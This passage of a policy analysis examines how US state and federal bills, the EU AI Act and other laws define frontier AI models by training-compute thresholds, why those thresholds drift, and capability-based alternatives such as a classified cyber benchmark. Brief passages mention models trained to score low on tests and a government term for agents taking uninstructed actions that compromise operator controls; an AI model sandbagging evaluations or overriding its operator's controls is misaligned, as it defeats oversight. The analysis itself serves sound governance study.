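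A company could not easily tell whether it met this description. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for its reporting rules. Until then, the order set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the general threshold remains in use. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order.

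California's SB 1047 used the same figure in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered a model if it was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a 10<sup>26</sup> model from 2024. The second test would probably have covered Heron. Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly replaced the performance test with a cost test.

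In the final draft, a model had to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. *Legal Considerations* points out that this reversed the effect of the extra test. In the May draft, the test was meant to include capable models that took little compute, while in the final draft it was meant to exclude cheap models that took a lot. The cost test would have changed nothing at first, since any model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost more than $100 million at the time. The draft also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

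A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, regardless of its performance or cost. The law also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. That definition determines what developers must assess and report, but it doesn't affect which models the law covers.

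The legislators knew that the cutoff could exclude some dangerous models. Their findings state that models developed by smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the RAISE Act's original definition with California's. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original definition combined a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

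Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using the same core template. A developer covered by one state's law will nearly always be covered by the other two.

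Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI *system* trained with more than a set amount of compute. The Act leaves the amount to a presidential decree, which sets it at the same 10<sup>26</sup>. A system must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people, which gives the science ministry some of the discretion that California's legislators avoided.

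### The two federal texts

Congress has not passed a definition of a frontier model. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for comment a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. On 23 July they introduced a much revised version of its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day as the latest action.

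The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the usual three conditions for a foundation model, but the sponsors' text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26". Read literally, that is 260 operations, which would cover every foundation model ever made. This is clearly a misprint, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives 10<sup>26</sup>.

A second drafting problem could matter more. The bill counts compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification". Elsewhere it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Such changes may involve no training, so it is unclear what compute a developer should add for them.

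The bill is also changing. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. According to a new summary her office published in November, the bill would now preserve state laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text had not appeared.

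Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for rules on frontier models, but says divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

### The revenue test

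The three state laws define a frontier developer only by the compute used to train its models. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. That revenue can come from any business. If a supermarket chain with enough revenue trained a frontier model, it would qualify even if the model earned nothing.

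Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) stresses that SB 53 also imposes duties on smaller developers. Any frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. Illinois will also require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

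In both New York's law and the Illinois Senate text, the main section on civil penalties applies only to large developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A small frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

Both texts are carelessly drafted in places. They set a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but they define only a large *developer*. The legislators presumably meant a frontier model that belongs to a large developer.

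A revenue test spares small companies heavy paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what an AI laboratory can afford. A start-up could raise billions from investors and spend $2 billion developing a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while earning $90 million a year. The state laws would not class it as a large developer, so it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

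The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the $500 million revenue test for large developers and excludes companies with revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer. A start-up with revenue between those thresholds could be a frontier developer but not a large one. If it earned $30 million, it would be neither, even with the same model and the same spending.

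The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well as revenue. A developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers must retain a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures. The start-up would be a large developer under this bill. If it earned only $10 million a year, it would not count as large, but it would still be a frontier developer with basic reporting duties. Counting both seems better than counting revenue alone, because the companies that train the biggest models often spend heavily for years before they earn much.

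Another House bill uses cost and revenue thresholds instead of a compute count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The operator's other income would not count toward the $500 million, and the bill would not cover a model that its developer had not yet released.

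### Who can move the line

A legislature can write the threshold that defines a frontier model into a statute or let an agency set it. According to *Legal Considerations*, an agency can usually update a rule faster than legislators can amend a law, and often knows the subject better, but opponents have more grounds to challenge a regulation in court than a statute.

The EU made its thresholds adjustable. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a form of legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can raise or lower the thresholds and add benchmarks to the test.

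SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its compute thresholds from 2027, but not its $100 million cost threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise both its compute and monetary thresholds, but not lower them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must set the thresholds to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. This requirement can conflict with the ban on lowering them. If a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to act.

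None of the three states gives an agency clear power to change the figure. New York's new AI office, in the Department of Financial Services, can make rules to implement the law, but rules generally can't override a definition in a statute. The office will recommend updates in a yearly report starting in 2028, and an Illinois agency will do the same starting in 2029.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider any federal definition and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. It must also consider how early a company could tell that the rules will apply, how simple the test is, and whether anyone outside the company could check the result.

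## Why does a training-compute threshold go out of date?

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations covers different models each year, even if nobody changes the law. Developers keep buying more computing power, so more of their models cross the threshold. They also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute, so models below the threshold become more capable. The threshold can therefore come to cover many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones.

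### Compute, capability and risk

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability, and capability as a stand-in for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that rules built on nested stand-ins are especially likely to drift from their purpose.

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was defensible when President Biden's order adopted it in October 2023. The most capable models of that period had taken 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or fewer, so the capabilities of any model above the threshold were unknown. That reasoning no longer applied once companies had built and tested such models. Maldonado says the current definitions have no strong technical basis.

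Even American rules set different thresholds. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* cites a Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in force since January 2025. It bans certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and requires investors to report others above 10<sup>23</sup>.

The law's purpose determines which kind of drift matters more. For a law meant to cover only the most advanced models, the main problem is that ordinary models keep crossing the threshold, whereas a law meant to cover every dangerous model mainly risks missing capable ones that stay below it.

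### More models above the line

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models that probably took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. They came from 12 companies, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI couldn't be sure whether another 22 models qualified. The list includes GPT-4, from March 2023, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European threshold is therefore low enough to include a model that now scores about 40 points below GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

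Far fewer had crossed the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI gave training-compute figures for 25 of the 33 models, and only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, were above it. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to have crossed the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

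| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

To make these projections, Epoch AI first estimates the largest training run of each year from the money available, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, and counts those above the threshold. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion for the largest cluster, and only one or two developers keep spending that much.

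The projections date from May 2025, so they indicate the direction of growth rather than the number of models today. They also leave out many models that a law might cover. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or set a record. It also counts each original training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, are a single entry.

A training-compute threshold goes out of date mainly because the largest training runs grow about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a threshold that equals the largest run when legislators choose it will be a twenty-fifth of the largest run two years later. Smaller companies can also reach the threshold over time because chips are becoming more plentiful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the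 AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The harm an outdated threshold does depends on the duties it triggers. Maldonado calls the cost of covering too many models a compliance tax. In California, New York and Illinois, that tax is light for a developer with less than $500 million in revenue. In Europe, a developer whose model is above 10<sup>25</sup> must assess and reduce systemic risks whatever its revenue, so an outdated threshold is a greater burden there.

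### The same ability for less compute

Suppose that in January 2025 a company needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model with a certain level of ability. If better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, another company could match that model in January 2027 with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is about a ninth of the threshold in New York's law, which takes effect that month. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the compute needed after *t* years is

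*C* = 10<sup>26</sup> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 40 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10<sup>24</sup> | 12 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7 months |

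Researchers have published estimates across this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4 times. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times from the falling price of running open models, which is only indirect evidence about training.

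The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the lowest training compute used to reach a given score has fallen. This is close to what a regulator needs to know, because it indicates how easily other developers can catch up. However, the figure is an average over several levels of ability, weighted by the writer's own judgement.

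Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. It gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The range is so wide because a good estimate requires each model's release date, training compute and ability, but companies often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks don't last long enough to compare models many years apart. Researchers can end up drawing a trend through a handful of models, which has occasionally produced absurd results such as growth of 30,000 times a year. More elaborate statistical methods need assumptions that may be false. For example, the same author had assumed in an earlier paper that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth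 as much as nine times slower.

Comparing two models trained with similar amounts of compute avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Epoch AI calculates that this implies an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

Some of the measured improvement may also come from training bigger models, not from new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. As Epoch AI describes the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If newer methods help more at larger scale, a developer who stays at the same scale will improve more slowly than the usual estimates suggest, and it will take longer before capable models can be trained with less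 compute than the threshold. But these experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

Even the low estimates are a problem for a threshold that is meant to last. If the compute needed halves each year, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup> model with a quarter of the compute after two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how this could eventually make every compute threshold useless, if somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

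### Distillation

A developer can also use less compute by starting from a model that already has the ability. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% as much compute to train.

Suppose a company has trained a large model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the model uses 400 billion parameters for each token. The company has this model write 10 trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes 6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than 2% of the American threshold. The European method also counts the compute used to write the answers, about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which brings the total to 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>,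 still just below the European threshold.

New York's original RAISE Act dealt with this by covering models distilled from a frontier model. Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments removed that provision when the state adopted California's wording. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention an Arizona bill that would also cover distilled models.

The gap is less serious because the large model has to exist first, and the law will normally cover its developer, who should already have looked for dangerous abilities. But the small model could belong to someone else, who may have no duty to test it or keep it secure. Capabilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that any frontier ability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This is partly because open models small enough to run on a personal computer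 are not far behind the frontier. Training a model of that size probably takes well under 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

For years, each new generation of GPT took about a hundred times as much compute to train as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for pretraining if OpenAI had kept to this pattern. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, but it did better on many useful tasks.

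Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the rise of reasoning models. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now do as well with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

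OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and rivals were already ahead in coding. It instead post-trained a smaller model as much as it could. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total.

If Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate of 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4.5 is about right, GPT-5 used less training compute than that. GPT-5, the record-holder of August 2025, would then not have been a frontier model under California's law, which took effect five months later. The estimate is too rough to be sure of this.

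The totals also leave out most of the computing behind a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments can reveal ways to train a model with less compute, so a larger research budget can lower the total used for the legal threshold.

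### Inference compute

No frontier statute sets its threshold by inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the European threshold, the revoked American order and British policy, and found that none of them mentions inference compute. He cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to build a model with frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold. Three involve training: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging a model that has already been trained. The fourth is to let the model compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to training compute.

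Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that can make many attempts or reason at length. He doesn't measure this saving, which would vary a great deal by task. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens raised scores far more in advanced mathematics than on medical questions.

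Adding inference compute to the training total would not fix the problem. A model that uses 400 billion parameters per token needs about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations to write 10 million tokens. That is enough to make a clear difference on a hard mathematics problem, but it is less than a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Counting all users' inference would give a much larger number, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity. A useful rule would have to consider how much compute a user can spend on one task, which the developer often doesn't control.

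### Checking a developer's figure

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI uses the number of parameters and training tokens, or the number of chips and the length of the run, if the company has disclosed them. Otherwise it estimates from the model's benchmark scores how much compute a model that good would normally take.

The benchmark method is too rough to settle close cases. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The estimate for GPT-4.5 also seems to come from this method, and an error of 2.2 times would be enough to move it above 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because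 their scores relate differently to training compute. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, and judged only that they were probably above 10<sup>25</sup>.

Regulators also struggle to establish how much compute a training run used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European and American rules relied on figures reported by the developers themselves, and that no government had an independent technical way to check them. The most practical evidence is the cloud provider's billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Suppose they show 50,000 chips for 56 days, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The run can't have taken more than 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but if the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, it took 9.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The records would therefore show that the run was large,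 but not whether it crossed the American threshold. A company that trains in its own data centre would have no such records.

Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which it was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise the training. A secure meter inside each chip would give better evidence. He cites one estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and another four years to get it into enough data centres.

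This matters most for models close to the threshold. A company that trained a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations would find it hard to claim it had used only a tenth of that, because its electricity use, chip purchases and staff would suggest a larger run.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should be a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. According to *Beyond Training*, Pistillo and colleagues also see thresholds as a practical tool, but want regulators to combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release.

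Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, while benchmark scores arrive only after the model exists. It is also harder to fake than a test result, because training at this scale needs a large data centre and a great deal of electricity. A developer that wanted a low benchmark score could train the model to do badly. A compute threshold also excludes nearly all developers, although this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. When California was debating SB 1047 in 2024, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost more than $100 million, so a university laboratory or a small start-up could tell without legal advice that the bill would not affect it.

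Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, rejected compute thresholds in a 2024 critique. In Ansari's summary, she argued that they are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objected that they don't account for what happens after training, when a model's abilities depend partly on how people use it. GPT-5 and distilled models are good evidence for her view that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable.

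Her critique is strongest against a law that uses compute alone to decide which general-purpose models it covers. A compute threshold used as a filter needs to be right much less often, as long as somebody checks the models it catches. The regulator can exempt a model that testing shows to be harmless, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets tested. The threshold should therefore be set low, and models that turn out to be harmless should be easy to exempt.

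European law is fairly close to this, because its threshold is low and the Commission can correct mistakes in both directions. In the three American states, no later test can change a classification based on compute. Hooker's argument therefore applies more strongly to the American laws, although their lighter duties make a mistake less serious.

The corporate lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a threshold could distort research. Developers might stop training just below it, or choose designs that use less compute only to stay under it. This could happen with models already close to the threshold. It seems unlikely to change what the leading companies do, because publishing a safety plan costs little compared with a training run and a better model is worth a lot to them.

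### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has tried to regulate a fast-moving technology with a fixed threshold before. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it limited exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) they could perform. As *Legal Considerations* recounts, commercially available computers soon became fast enough to meet the definition. The Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming American computer makers.

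Eventually MTOPS itself stopped being a useful measure. For several years afterwards, the export controls were ineffective at best.

Compute thresholds for AI could fail in both of these ways. If the problem is only that too many models have crossed 10<sup>26</sup>, legislators can choose a higher number. But if abilities come increasingly from distillation and inference, changing the number won't help much, because training compute will no longer separate the models the law is meant to cover from the rest. A regulator then needs the power to change the measure as well as the number.

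### Europe's choice and California's review

The European Commission has both powers but has not changed the threshold so far, and the Act contains no formula for updating it automatically.

MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies in October 2025, including work on compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it periodically. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross 10<sup>25</sup> in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

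Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would have left only two of the 25 models for which Epoch AI had a figure in mid-2025 on the list. But GPT-5 might have escaped the presumption too, and the Commission would then have had to designate it individually. Keeping the low threshold and quickly exempting models well behind the frontier would address the same complaint with less risk. However, it would give the Commission more work and leave companies less certain while they waited for a decision.

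California's yearly review is weaker, because only the legislature can act on its recommendations. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, called 10<sup>26</sup> only "an acceptable starting point". New York and Illinois have copied the number into their statutes, so if California changed it, its threshold would differ from theirs until their legislatures passed new laws.

### Limits on American agencies

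Congress could avoid this problem by letting a federal agency set the threshold, but agencies can't move quickly either. An agency that wants to change a rule normally has to publish a proposal, give the public time to comment, respond to the comments and publish a final version. *Legal Considerations* says reaching the final version can take several months to several years. The rule then usually can't take effect for at least another 30 to 60 days. If the rule is economically important, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months.

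If the whole process takes 18 months and efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen about fivefold between the proposal and the date the rule takes effect. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived a 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the comment period. But these shortcuts leave less opportunity for public comments to reveal mistakes before a rule takes effect.

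A court can also strike down a new threshold. Until 2024, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and follow the agency's reading only if its arguments persuade them.

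*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a dispute over small electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for these motors but had defined them only vaguely. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court upheld the department's definition because the law was ambiguous and the definition was reasonable. Today the court would be more likely to choose whichever of the two definitions it thought closer to the statute.

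A federal law that only said "frontier model", without clearly telling an agency to define the term, would invite the same kind of lawsuit. *Loper Bright* is much less of a threat to an agency's definition if Congress explicitly gives the agency the power to write one. The FRONTIER Act explicitly lets a Commerce official raise its thresholds, so a court would probably uphold a higher number. But that power may not let the official switch to a different measure, such as inference compute or the results of capability tests.

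Congress could instead give the agency broad power to decide what counts as a frontier model. That would raise a different legal problem, the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 2022. Under this doctrine, an agency can't claim authority over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that licenses frontier models and has used a compute threshold for ten years. A new kind of AI then reaches the frontier with little training compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover it. A court sceptical of regulation could strike down the change on the ground that Congress had never clearly approved the expansion.

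## Would another kind of definition hold up better?

A good definition of frontier AI would let developers know before release whether their models qualify. It would also be reliable to measure, hard for companies to game, and able to keep up with progress. A training-compute threshold makes it easy to tell before release whether a model qualifies, but it keeps up poorly with progress. Lawmakers could instead define frontier AI by what a model can do, how it compares with the best models, who made it, how many people use it, how unfamiliar it is, or how much harm it might cause.

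### Capability: Executive Order 14409

The United States is already trying a definition based on capability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic surveillance and codes, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. The order does not mention training compute or generality.

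Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate between officials who worried about cyberattacks and those who worried about stifling innovation. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before its release, and the final order cut this to 30.

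The scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" chosen with the help of officials. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

The government soon used stronger methods. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public use. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a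 broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. That fairly describes how the government treated these models, but the episode provides little evidence of how well a capability threshold works. The agencies had until 1 August to set a threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so officials in June were probably relying on their own judgement of each model.

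### What the government has published since August

The administration finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that officials described it on 4 August to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that were not invited learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

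Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If this account is right, the government's definition combines a model's capability, its position relative to other models, and its risk, and excludes open-weight models.

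That exclusion has little to do with what a model can do. If an open-weight model and a closed one got the same score on the benchmark, only the closed one would qualify, even though its developer could still withdraw it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) points out that the exclusion covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. The exclusion may spare smaller American companies some paperwork, but it could also send their customers to closed models that appear to have government approval. Mitchell reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models, but even if they did, Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer.

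The companies and the government don't have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted Astra. In mid-October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

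The agencies' later publications deal with other matters. On 16 October, the NSA and two other agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes a new term from those practices, "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. SI ("super intelligence") is the government's new name for all AI, so the term doesn't distinguish frontier models from narrow systems such as spam filters.

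The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) covers a joint statement of 2 December. In it, the agencies confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, and did not name the affected systems. Neither document specifies what score would make a developer's model a covered frontier model.

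### The cost of a secret test

Suppose a start-up with no security-cleared staff builds a model for repairing software. The model may also be good at attacking software, but the start-up can't run the benchmark to find out whether the model qualifies, so it can't plan for a 30-day review. It can ask the government for a decision, but it can't check a score it thinks is wrong.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

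There are good reasons to keep some of the test secret. Developers can't train a model to score higher or lower on questions they haven't seen. Semafor's *View* adds that early access could give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private. The article also acknowledges that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods.

These reasons justify hiding the questions, but not everything about the threshold. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that bring a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish a compute or capability screen for AI and keep the detailed tests secret, so that a company would at least know when to expect a review.

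### How a capability score can mislead

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that a government benchmark is a better basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. A benchmark can cover a dangerous model even if its developer used little compute. But its results are only as good as the testers' efforts to bring out what the model can do.

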